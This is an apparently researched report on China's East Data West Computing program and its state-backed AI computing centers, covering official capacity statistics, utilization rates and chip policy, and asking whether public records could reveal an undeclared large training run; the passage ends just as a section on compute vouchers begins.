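# China's state computing programs and official computing-power statistics: what they disclose and whether they could hide AI training

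## What is East Data West Computing, and who builds China's state-backed compute?

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government program, launched in February 2022, that steers data center construction toward eight regions, four of them in the country's poorer, energy-rich interior. Central and local governments also pay for AI computing centers, subsidize the companies that rent time on them, and link the facilities into what officials call a national integrated computing network. They publish a running total of the country's computing power. For AI chips, the total was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second), up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

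Large AI models need computing power that few organizations have. The Chinese programs therefore raise the AI governance question of whether a state could train such a model in secret and whether outsiders could detect the training from public records.

### Chips, training and computing speed

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel. Most are graphics processors (GPUs). The American company Nvidia leads the world market, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Manufacturers mount the chips on cards and fit several cards into a server. For the biggest jobs, data-center operators connect thousands of cards with fast cables to form a single cluster. Chinese officials call the capacity of these chips intelligent computing power (智能算力) and distinguish it from the capacity of ordinary servers and supercomputers. An intelligent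 computing center is a data center built around AI chips.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training produces the model by processing a huge quantity of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Every step depends on the one before, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so a large training run occupies thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it breaks up into small jobs that separate machines can handle. Xinhua reported that Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a government research institute, expects inference to make up 85 percent of China's intelligent computing by 2030. But operators can switch many chips between training and inference, and a capacity figure does not show how much is used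 for each.

Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese officials often shorten PFLOPS to "P", so 100,000P means 100 EFLOPS. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)'s *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) equates one EFLOPS in its glossary with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or two million ordinary laptops.

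The size of a training run is a total rather than a speed, and it follows from a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × running time in seconds

Running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, 10,000 chips with a peak of 1 PFLOPS each would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Their combined peak would be 10 EFLOPS, or 0.4 percent of the September 2026 total. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at that date.

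The percentage holds only if both figures use the same number format. A chip can store each number in 32 bits (FP32) or 16 bits (FP16). Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second, and 16 bits are enough for much of AI training. The same AI chip therefore scores several times higher in FP16 than in FP32, so a national total means little without its number format. 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT)'s *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), an annual bluebook on computing power from MIIT's research academy, uses FP32 for its estimates of 2023 capacity.

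Suppose several governments agreed to limit AI training, for instance by banning runs above a certain number of operations or by requiring notice of them. A finished model is poor evidence of how much computation went into it, and a data center in the middle of a training run looks from the outside much like any other busy data center. Inspectors could examine the facilities they knew about, but a clean result would prove little if the state had others. Each state would therefore have to declare what compute it has, where it is and who controls it, and the other parties would need some way to check the list. Nuclear safeguards also start with a state's declaration of its nuclear material. An undeclared training run here means one that the agreement would require a state to report but that the state doesn't. China's statistics serve economic planning and were never meant as such a declaration,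 though they include some of the same information.

### The agencies and the builders

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, and three other departments approved the program's hubs. The National Data Administration (NDA), created under the NDRC in 2023, now helps lead work on the national computing network and publishes a yearly report on the country's digital development. MIIT regulates the telecom industry, writes its five-year plan and announces capacity totals. MIIT's academy, CAICT, supplies estimates, definitions and provincial rankings.

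Responsibilities overlap a good deal. The 2023 action plan came from six central bodies, including the education ministry, the central bank and the commission that supervises the large state-owned companies (SASAC). Both the NDA and MIIT publish a figure for intelligent computing power at the end of 2025. The NDA's is 1.59 million PFLOPS, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the trade-promotion council CCPIT. MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives 1,590 EFLOPS, which is the same number in other units. The two agencies probably rely on one count, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

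Provincial and city governments compete for projects and add their own money and targets. 廉鹏 (Lian Peng, 2026) reported that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI. This includes 50 million yuan of compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power, and 20 million yuan of similar vouchers for AI models. The city has also created a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Chongqing's June 2026 plan, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), sets targets of 100 EFLOPS of AI computing that the city government can dispatch to users by 2027, and more than 10,000 companies using compute.

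The three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, do much of the building. They were running data centers well before the program launched in 2022. China Telecom began its data-center park in Guizhou in 2013, and its cloud arm, 天翼云 (2022), noted at the launch that the company's existing sites closely matched the new hubs. The operators have since shifted money from mobile networks to AI. Their total capital spending fell in 2025 while their spending on AI computing rose, according to an investor research note, *通信行业研究*, which puts the capacity under China Mobile's management at more than 80 EFLOPS. That would be about 5 percent of the national total for that year, if the company and the ministry count in the same format. China Mobile has since contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing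 scale surges* (September 2026).

Private companies are the largest users. CAICT attributed 52 percent of China's intelligent computing power in 2023 to the internet industry, which includes Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some private firms also build inside the hubs. A privately led group of projects in Inner Mongolia reached the delivery stage in October 2026, according to the state broadcaster's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (央视新闻 [CCTV News], 2026). At the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, private contractors maintain some of the machine rooms, and more than ten private firms help match customers with capacity. A facility's owner, its operator and the users of its chips may thus be separate organizations, some state-owned and some private.

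### Eight hubs and ten clusters

On 17 February 2022, the NDRC, the cyberspace administration, MIIT and the National Energy Administration announced that they had approved eight national hubs and planned ten data-center clusters within them. *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022), a bilingual news item from China Daily's website, describes this as completing the overall layout for a national system of data centers. Guizhou had already received approval as a hub in May 2021, according to *“东数西算”加快推进贵州聚力打通“数”动脉* by the *Guizhou Daily* reporter Zeng Shuai (曾帅).

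A hub is a whole region or province, and a cluster is the smaller area inside it where the data centers are supposed to be located. The details in the third column below come from an October 2026 CCTV News broadcast, *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长*, and have a promotional slant.

| Hub | Clusters | Role or local advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves the capital, with one-way delay under 2 milliseconds |
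| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; the Yangtze Delta demonstration zone near Shanghai | Wuhu sells several types of computing as a packaged product |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and returns the results |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chongqing sends data some 2,000 km to Xinjiang for model training |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | More than 85 percent green power |
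| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, mild climate, data centers in caves |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Model training, mainly on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Dry, cool air, with an average temperature of 8.8°C |

The economic reason for the program is that demand for computing is concentrated in the eastern cities, where land and electricity are scarce, while the west has more land, wind, sun and hydropower than its local customers can use. In 2025 China's computing centers used nearly as much electricity as two Three Gorges dams generate in a year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). The government also wanted to bring an industry to the poorer provinces, an aim that Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) mentioned alongside energy when it reported the launch.

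Distance limits which computing work can move west. A signal in optical fiber takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers, and the equipment along the route adds more delay. Payments, games and factory controls cannot always wait that long, so they stay in the east. Backups, offline analysis and AI training can move. The chips in a training cluster must be close to one another, but they can be far from the people who ordered the work, who only need to send in the data and download the finished model. In the 2023 plan, MIIT accordingly gave priority to the western hubs, along with places that already had a strong AI industry, as sites for intelligent computing centers.

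Qingyang, in a poor part of Gansu, was the last of the hubs to get going. CCTV News reported in October 2026 that after five years it had more than 110,000 racks in operation and 306 EFLOPS, almost all of it AI computing. Another 12,000 racks were about to open there for training and inference.

### How officials steer construction

The program first affects where a company builds a large data center, because officials expect big new facilities to go inside the clusters. Officials also watch rack occupancy (上架率), the share of a data center's racks that hold equipment. If an area's average is below 50 percent, the 2023 plan calls for closer scrutiny of whether any new project there is justified.

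Energy approval gives the government more control. Under Chinese law, a large energy user must pass an energy-conservation review before construction starts, and planning officials can stop a project at that point. The main measure for data centers is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and other overheads use 0.25 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses. MIIT's 2026 plan gives 1.25 as the 2025 level for new large facilities and requires less than 1.2 by 2030.

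After a data center opens, local authorities carry out yearly energy inspections organized by MIIT. Shanghai's 2026 inspections are to cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the city's economic commission. Chinese statisticians usually define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is around 2 megawatts. The 10,000-chip cluster in the example above would draw several times that. Shanghai's energy officials can therefore legally enter any building big enough for a serious training run, but their task is to check energy use and doesn't include examining what the chips compute.

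The 2026 texts mostly encourage data centers to use green power. MIIT favors direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers, wants automatic monitoring of how much green electricity the centers use, and is studying a certificate for "green computing power".

The state has to provide the network for computing capacity in the west to be useful. MIIT's targets for 2025 included a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds between important facilities within a hub. It also wanted 80 percent of links between clusters to have a delay of no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. China Daily reported that by September 2026 officials had counted more than 70 dedicated transmission channels between the hubs and other key regions.

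Construction has spread beyond the areas designated in 2022. Xinjiang has no hub, but Chongqing's plan backs a computing base there with clusters of 10,000 cards or more, and the oil city of Karamay is becoming a computing center, according to *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) on CCTV's website (央视网). Anyone monitoring only the ten clusters would miss both.

### What the program has built

By the end of June 2024, according to CAICT, investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) and had attracted more than 200 billion yuan in additional investment. The hubs held over 1.95 million racks, of which about 63 percent had equipment in them and some 700,000 were empty. That occupancy rate was only slightly above the national average, which was close to 60 percent at the end of 2023. Occupied racks may hold idle chips, so rack occupancy does not measure chip utilization, the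 share of the chips' time or peak capacity that goes into actual work.

The figure of 1.95 million racks probably covers the ten clusters, or projects under the program, rather than every data center in the hub regions. China had more than 8.1 million racks in use at the end of 2023, so the figure would give the hubs less than a quarter of the total. That share seems low because three of the hubs are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where most of the country's computing demand arises.

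These appear to be the latest figures that officials have published for the hubs as a group. For the country as a whole, newer ones exist:

| Date | Racks in use nationwide |
|---|---|
| Launch, early 2022 | 5 million |
| End of 2023 | over 8.1 million |
| End of 2025 | over 13.73 million |
| June 2026 | 15.56 million |

The first of these comes from the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu), which put total computing power at the launch at 130 EFLOPS. The number of racks has since tripled, but racks are a poor guide to AI capacity. Qingyang, for example, has about 0.7 percent of the country's racks but about 12 percent of its intelligent computing power, assuming local and national officials measure that power the same way.

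Several other western hubs have grown quickly. Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 level, and spent more than 22 billion yuan on computing facilities that year, according to China Daily (2026). That is about half the 43.5 billion yuan that CAICT reported for all eight hubs up to mid-2024. Either investment has accelerated greatly or the two figures count different kinds of spending, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which. Hohhot reported 125 EFLOPS at the end of the last five-year plan, 96 percent of it AI computing. The nearby Horinger district had 26 computing centers under construction in November 2026.

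CAICT's bluebook doesn't show whether computing has moved west. It attributes 91 percent of the country's computing equipment by capacity in 2023 to the eastern provinces, but CAICT bases that estimate on server sales, and it explains Beijing's lead by the purchases of internet companies and banks based there. A server that a Beijing company buys may well run in Inner Mongolia, so the figure is better evidence of who owns the machines than of where they are. It also predates most of the growth in Qingyang and Guizhou.

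### The targets for 2025 and 2030

In October 2023 MIIT and its five partners set yearly goals for the whole country:

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Intelligent share of the total | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Intelligent computing centers | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The total in the first row includes ordinary servers and supercomputers. The implied 2025 goal for AI computing is about 105 EFLOPS (35% of 300 EFLOPS).

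China passed these targets almost at once. At the end of 2023 it had 230 EFLOPS in total and 60 intelligent computing centers, already more than the 2025 goal, though CAICT counts only centers with at least 500 AI cards and the 2023 plan states no such threshold. By the end of 2025, intelligent computing power alone had reached 1,590 EFLOPS, fifteen times the implied goal. Not all of that gap is necessarily growth. The 230 EFLOPS was an FP32 figure, and a change of format could by itself multiply the reported capacity of the same chips, so how much of the gap is growth depends on how officials calculate the total.

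In September 2026, MIIT published its targets for 2030, which call for intelligent computing power to rise from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 44 percent a year. Capacity had already reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of that month, after growing 146 percent in twelve months, so growth of about 37 percent a year from then on would meet the target. Given the experience of the 2023 plan, 9,800 EFLOPS looks more like a minimum than a forecast. The ministry also calls for clusters of 10,000 cards and of 100,000 or more, and for greater efforts to adapt facilities to Chinese-made chips.

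The same plan gives a five-year total of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) for investment in information infrastructure. This covers the whole sector, which is also meant to add 5G base stations and fast broadband, and according to a note to the table, it includes investment by the telecom operators and the larger internet companies. Press reports tend to put the figure next to the computing target, as if it were the budget for meeting that target. The total is barely higher than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years. If AI capacity is to grow sixfold on a flat budget, either computing must take a much larger share of the money or each yuan must buy far more computing, which cheaper and faster chips would help with.

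### Orders, funding and counting

The government's orders mainly set the conditions for building. Officials approve hubs, can refuse a project at the energy review, set efficiency limits and send inspectors. They have more direct control over the three telecom operators, because the state owns them and SASAC, which supervises them, signed the 2023 plan. When China Mobile builds a data park in a hub, its reasons are partly commercial and partly political, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each matters. The government has to rely on permits, prices and persuasion to influence private cloud companies. MIIT does not say how much of the 9,800 EFLOPS target any given company must build.

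Public funding is harder to trace. Some of it is explicit, such as Hohhot's vouchers and industry fund. The 2023 plan adds state investment funds, loan guarantees, green bonds and property trusts, and it invites "social capital" into the industry. That phrase covers any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and state-run banks, according to a footnote in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The 200 billion yuan that the hubs attracted could also be largely state money, if state-owned companies and banks are counted. CAICT does not break down that sum or the 43.5 billion.

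Much of the compute in the national total is capacity that the government neither ordered nor paid for. This includes most of the internet companies' chips, which made up more than half of the country's AI computing in 2023 by CAICT's estimate. The government's knowledge of this capacity depends on owners' reports and on the national monitoring and dispatch platform, which was connected to about 70 percent of the country's intelligent computing resources by August 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily.

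## Who funds, owns and uses the government-backed intelligent computing centers?

### How a local center comes about

Most local centers start with a city, district or county government that wants an AI industry. The new five-year plans of 119 cities mention AI, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅 (Huxiu). Local governments measure their progress in money invested, racks installed and PFLOPS, and a computing center adds to all three. Even counties have joined in, such as Dong'e in Shandong, which once planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan.

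The government usually acts through a company it owns, which Chinese analysts call a local state platform (地方国资平台). In Wenzhou, for example, the municipal data group opened the city's AI computing center. Part of the money may come from a government investment fund. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, has a 2 billion yuan fund that had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for electricity and computing facilities, as 张璐璐 and 徐午馨 (Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin, 2026) reported in *China Information News*.

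The next step is a tender for a contractor. In Dezhou, also in Shandong, the winner of a project worth about 200 million yuan had to design, build and equip the center, then run it for at least five years. The tender also set a minimum for the center's yearly computing revenue. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, described these terms in early 2025 as a reaction to earlier projects, in which governments had paid for a building and chips before looking for a competent operator.

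The customers are mostly local. The center in Dalian has served 174 research teams and 55 companies, according to CAICT's 2025 report on the uses of such centers, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. Customers who train a model from scratch usually rent whole servers by the month. Those who adapt an existing model (fine-tuning) or run a finished one pay by the card-hour, which is one AI card for one hour. Many local governments pay part of these bills, so some of a center's sales revenue is also public money.

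The centers' finances are often poor. One center of about 1,000 cards in a western city costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If customers used every card around the clock, the running cost would be about 3.4 yuan per card-hour. At 30 percent use, it would be more than 11 yuan. Small western centers lose money when use falls below about 70 percent, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another Huxiu article. In Wuxi, a city platform that pools 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers had 17 customers and total sales of about 24 million yuan when CAICT described it in late 2025. That is less than the yearly running cost of the western center above, although the Wuxi centers may also sell capacity directly.

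### Telecom operators, clouds and local platforms

郭进 (Guo Jin, 2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, used a CAICT classification to divide the market among four kinds of operator in the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*. The local platforms' share in the table is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares.

| Operator | Market share | Business in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
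| Three state telecom operators | 28% | Profitable overall |
| Public cloud companies | 25% | Moving from loss to profit |
| Specialist computing providers | 22% | Leaders rent out 70–80% in advance; many small firms lose money |
| Local state platforms | about 25% | With the small providers, hold most of the idle capacity |

These are shares of the market for computing that operators sell to others. They probably leave out the chips that internet companies buy for their own products, which would explain why the internet industry's share was over half in CAICT's national estimate.

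Local platforms look much smaller when measured by investment. The business magazine *Caijing* projected capital spending of more than 130 billion yuan by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in 2024. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to put 84.5 billion yuan into computing that year. *Caijing* found only 27.5 billion yuan in 30 tenders from local governments and other state-owned companies between January and October, but considered that record very incomplete. Huxiu's count of 458 tenders for the year suggests that *Caijing* missed most projects, though many of the 458 may have been small.

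The telecom operators are more like the private clouds than like a city platform. China Mobile has a single cluster of 6.93 EFLOPS in Harbin, which CAICT called the largest of any telecom operator in the world. The operators also develop AI themselves. China Telecom trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a pool of 10,000 Chinese-made cards near Shanghai, and China Mobile trained one with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If every parameter was active at each step, China Mobile's run would have needed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, more than half as many as the 90-day example in the previous section. When an operator trains its own model, a state-owned company supplies the chips, the staff and the model, and no outside customer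 would know about the run.

Private cloud companies sell computing to the public and train their own models on the same kind of equipment. Alibaba designed its largest type of cluster to expand to 100,000 chips. Private firms also run computing for state-owned companies. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, built a 1.42 EFLOPS center with Baidu's cloud division and has used it to train driving software more than 30,000 times.

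### The Siming center in Xiamen

The Siming Intelligent Computing Center, in a Xiamen software park, shows how these roles mix. Siming District's science and technology bureau developed it with the Xiamen branch of China Mobile. In April 2026 the Fujian Provincial People's Government put its capacity at over 2,200 of the city's 2,660 PFLOPS of public computing. By then the center had joined the national computing network.

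The center has customers in 12 sectors, including healthcare, education and manufacturing, and has set up 45 applications for them. It hosts an alliance of universities that includes Xiamen University and Huaqiao University. The city and the district pay up to 60 percent of users' computing costs. The provincial government did not publish how many companies pay to use the center or how heavily the chips are used.

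Its capacity figure is also hard to interpret because it combines "self-built" and "integrated" resources. "Integrated" probably refers to machines elsewhere that the center can rent out. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how many chips are in the software park or who owns the rest. If the owners of the integrated machines also report them, the machines could be counted twice.

If all 2,200 PFLOPS belonged to one well-connected cluster, the example run from the previous section, which takes 90 days on 10 EFLOPS, would take about 409 days. Most local centers are smaller. Wuhan's, which opened in May 2021, has 400 PFLOPS, so the same run would take the whole center about six years. The center has attracted more than 400 companies, so each company's average share is about 1 PFLOPS, roughly the peak of one fast AI chip.

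### How many centers there are

Officials and journalists have published several counts of centers, and each covers something different:

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 60 centers | Sites with at least 500 AI cards |
| End of 2025 | 42 large clusters | Clusters of the 10,000-card class |
| June 2026 | More than 500 centers in use, nearly 400 under construction or planned | Size threshold unclear |
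| September 2026 | 52 facilities | Sites with more than 10,000 AI chips |

The first figure comes from CAICT and the second from the NDA's yearly report. Huxiu attributed the third to the NDA as well. The third count may include sites with fewer than 500 cards, so comparing the first and third rows doesn't show that the number of centers grew eightfold in two and a half years.

The second and fourth rows are closer to each other, and they imply that the number of very large sites rose by about a quarter in nine months while total national intelligent computing power rose by 63 percent. If both series are sound, most of the growth came from larger sites, faster chips or additions to smaller sites, which a count of sites does not measure.

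A facility with 10,000 chips also may not be able to use them all to train one model. An Lin, who heads a research center at Alibaba Cloud, sorted the country's supposed 10,000-card clusters into three groups. A "fake" cluster has its cards scattered over several data centers. A "pseudo" cluster has them in one building, but different groups of cards work on different models. A "true" cluster can use all its cards to train one model at once. Alibaba Cloud sells large clusters and gains from doubts about its rivals' clusters, but the distinction is real. A true cluster needs a fast internal network, software that divides up the work, and a way to carry on when cards fail. The official count of 52 facilities does not show how many meet these requirements.

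### How much of the capacity is idle

Chinese journalists have reported on idle computing centers since early 2024. ChinaTalk's account in early 2025 drew on investigations published the previous November by *Caijing* and the technology outlet TMTPost. Companies and local governments had rushed to buy chips during the AI boom of 2023, and many did not know how to run them. In November 2025 CAICT wrote that the load on AI computing facilities varied widely and singled out those led by local governments and state platforms as needing improvement, but it gave no breakdown by owner. By mid-2026 a JPMorgan report was circulating in China that estimated up to 80 percent of the country's data centers might be idle. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a reply by a Chinese commentator, objected that the estimate combined ordinary data centers with AI centers.

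The same reply listed five meanings of "utilization" in the industry: how many racks hold equipment, how many machines stay switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, how much of a training run isn't lost to waiting and breakdowns, and how much capacity brings in real business. A center can rate high on one measure and low on another. The western center with 1,000 cards had equipment in fewer than half of its racks, and the servers in those racks were in use less than 30 percent of the time.

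Much of the apparent conflict between the published figures comes from these different meanings:

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | June 2026 | "Utilization" of all computing facilities, probably rack occupancy |
| 36.8% | 2025 | AI card-hours used, as a share of those supplied |
| 32% | First half of 2024 | The same |
| About 30% | Mid-2026 | Useful output as a share of the chips' rated speed |

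Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the highest figure, which comes from MIIT. It would be a plausible increase from the rack occupancy of close to 60 percent at the end of 2023, but rack occupancy does not measure chip use.

The figure Chinese critics quote most is CAICT's 36.8 percent utilization rate. Centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion. A card available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to only about 434,000 cards. Chinese buyers took more than 2.7 million AI cards in 2024, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that CAICT cites. The 36.8 percent therefore seems to cover only a fraction of the country's chips, perhaps those that centers offer for rent to outsiders. It does not support commentators' claim that over 60 percent of China's AI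 computing is idle. Even so, the 2.4 billion unused card-hours are equivalent to about 274,000 cards sitting idle for a year.

The 30 percent figure comes from a talk by Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud at a 2026 conference in Shanghai. He said that chips run on average at about 60 percent of the speed they should reach and carry about half of a full load, and he multiplied the two to get 30 percent. Part of this loss is normal, since CAICT regards 40 to 50 percent of peak speed as a good result even on a busy training cluster. The 30 percent figure counts slow chips as a loss, while the 36.8 percent figure counts only unused hours, so they can't confirm each other, although the Huxiu article that reported Zhang's talk treated them as independent confirmations.

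Use varies with a center's size and ownership, so the national average is less informative. Guo's figures put the best centers of around 1,000 cards at 60 to 85 percent use, and most state-owned centers and centers in western China of that size at 25 to 45 percent. Clusters of 10,000 cards fill more than 70 percent of their racks, but their servers are in use only 25 to 40 percent of the time, so large sites have idle chips too. Guo does not explain how those rates were measured. CAICT highlights successes, such as a center in Ningbo that has reported over 80 percent use since it opened in January 2023 and has more than 40 user organizations.

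Demand for data centers varies within western China. Huxiu described an unnamed western park where use stayed below 50 percent for the year and less than 20 percent of the racks were filled in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made cards. Yet Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and close to Beijing, has attracted many large technology companies. Its operating and planned data centers total about 12.5 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts running in 2025. Huxiu called this a tenfold expansion, which will be true only if companies build everything they have planned.

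### Why chips stand unused

Small centers have too little computing for the largest jobs. CAICT's rule is that a basic model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a cluster of 10,000 advanced cards, while a center of around 100 PFLOPS can fine-tune or run models with about ten billion parameters. The 90-day example run would take a 100 PFLOPS center 25 years. Small centers can still do most training jobs, since about 90 percent of them fine-tune smaller models, but these jobs need little computing. The first stage of training a large model takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing, and small centers can't host that stage.

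Many centers also planned for training demand that then shrank. In 2023 more than a hundred Chinese companies and institutes were developing foundation models. TMTPost reported that only about 10 percent of the 188 officially approved models were still in active training by October 2024, though ChinaTalk noted that this figure had no source. Users now mostly want inference, and most of them are far from the western centers. Guo put western China's share of intelligent computing capacity at 32.6 percent in June 2026 and its share of demand at 11 percent. Guo's figures for the east were 55.9 percent of capacity and 74 percent of demand. A signal from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is far too long for inference that needs a quick reply.

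Mixing chip brands makes the problem worse. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes how moving a model to another maker's chip can mean rewriting much of the code and retesting it. Each Chinese maker has its own drivers and programming tools, so a center with four brands is in effect four small centers. Customers avoid the brands with the weakest software. Guo found that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips were running close to full capacity, while most of those with lesser brands stood idle. Resale prices also suggest that customers prefer certain chips, since some high-end cards that their owners had written off over five years were again worth 70 percent of the original price.

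The last cause is management. Some owners run a center like an office building, putting up the halls, installing servers and waiting for tenants. But customers also need help moving their models, repairing faults and tuning the software, and a city platform may employ nobody who can do that. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, attributes the overbuilding and the fragmented facilities to rivalry between local governments.

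### Whether demand in 2026 has filled the gap

Demand for computing power has grown. Chinese users' daily token consumption rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the cards in the company's cloud servers were idle. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130 percent in the first half of 2026. Dong Longfei of the chipmaker Moore Threads told 杨洁 (Yang Jie, 2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场*, that computing power was in short supply, though a company that sells AI chips has an interest in saying so.

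The shortage is of good chips. Guo quoted an estimate that Chinese customers would need 2,576.5 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026, and concluded from the June total of 2,185 that the country was short. The official total passed the estimated need by the end of September, but it counts every chip, including slow and badly supported ones. 李紫嫣 and 王鹏 (Li Ziyan and Wang Peng, 2026), analysts at the credit-rating agency Dagong, describe periodic shortages coexisting with long-term idleness. 半月谈 (Banyuetan), a magazine published by Xinhua, reached the same conclusion in June and called it a structural mismatch.

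There is little sign that the new demand has reached the weak centers. In CAICT's statistics, the share of card-hours used rose only from 32 percent in early 2024 to 36.8 percent in 2025. Guo still gave 36.8 percent as the current rate in October 2026, so a newer figure may not exist. Rising demand could have put many of the idle cards to use since then, but national capacity more than doubled in a year, so there would also have been many new cards to fill.

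### Rules that favor Chinese chips

The government has pushed the centers it supports toward Chinese chips, first with incentives and then with requirements. In late 2024, TMTPost reported that the NDRC had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for centers in the national hubs if they used Huawei chips. National capacity has more than tripled since mid-2025, so officials either granted many exceptions or soon ended the freeze.

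Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity costs by up to 50 percent for large facilities that use Chinese chips, according to Tao (2025) in *China's AI compute centers*, a note from the consultancy Sinolytics. By November 2025, new guidelines required any data center with government support to use only Chinese chips, and projects still under construction had to replace foreign ones. Tao doesn't quote the guidelines, and their reach depends on what counts as support. They would apply to many private data centers if a cheap electricity tariff is enough, but mainly to the local platforms if support means direct state investment.

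Chinese makers' share of the country's AI card sales doubled from 15 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, when they shipped more than 820,000 cards. They still can't meet demand. Huxiu estimated that suitable Chinese production lines make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese chips is more than 4.2 million. The local platforms have to buy Chinese chips and compete with Alibaba and China Mobile for the best ones, and their customers are the least able to rewrite software for the rest.

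The largest Chinese-made cluster, built by the server maker Sugon, has 100,000 cards, but the software lags far behind the hardware. Sugon executive Li Bin told 中国证券报 (2026), a financial daily, that leading Chinese developers had completed full training runs on about 10,000 of the cards and that no model had yet run on all 100,000. He said it was hard to get more performance out of a model even with that many cards.

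### Tenders, filings and announcements as evidence

A tender is usually the most precise public document about a site. It can give the price, chip type, number of servers and operator's obligations. Two China Mobile tenders called for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei Ascend chips, or about 37,000 to 74,000 chips at four to eight per server. The list of winners identifies the dealers who supplied them. But a tender records only what the buyer meant to purchase, not when the machines started up or what they have computed since.

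Stock-exchange filings show whether a listed data-center company makes money, but they usually cover all its sites together. Sinnet (光环新网), for example, installed 26,000 racks in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and lost about 759 million yuan. Around 60 percent of its racks were occupied. Such losses are good evidence of weak demand because companies have no reason to exaggerate them to shareholders. Some of the biggest owners don't publish filings. Huawei and ByteDance are not listed, so *Caijing* left them out of its estimate.

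Local announcements, such as Xiamen's, give the users and the headline capacity, but they are the most biased source. Officials whose targets are set in PFLOPS benefit from reporting a large number, and nobody audits it publicly. Contracted power is not a reliable check because, according to Li and Wang, data centers apply for enough electricity to run every rack at full load, and their actual load is much lower. Estimates based on contracted power would therefore overstate the computing.

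Public documents are also most common for the sites that matter least for a large training run. A city platform that spends public money has to hold a tender, and its officials want publicity. A private company can buy chips for its own cluster without a tender or publicity. For such purchases, *Caijing* used Nvidia's accounts, which showed $6.16 billion of revenue from China in the first half of 2024. As buyers switch to Huawei, which doesn't publish comparable sales figures, Nvidia's accounts cover less and less of the market.

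## How do compute vouchers work, and what do they reveal?

Most local governments that issue compute vouchers (算力券) pay only after the computing has taken place, so somebody has to prove that it did.

### One voucher in Shenzhen, from application to payment

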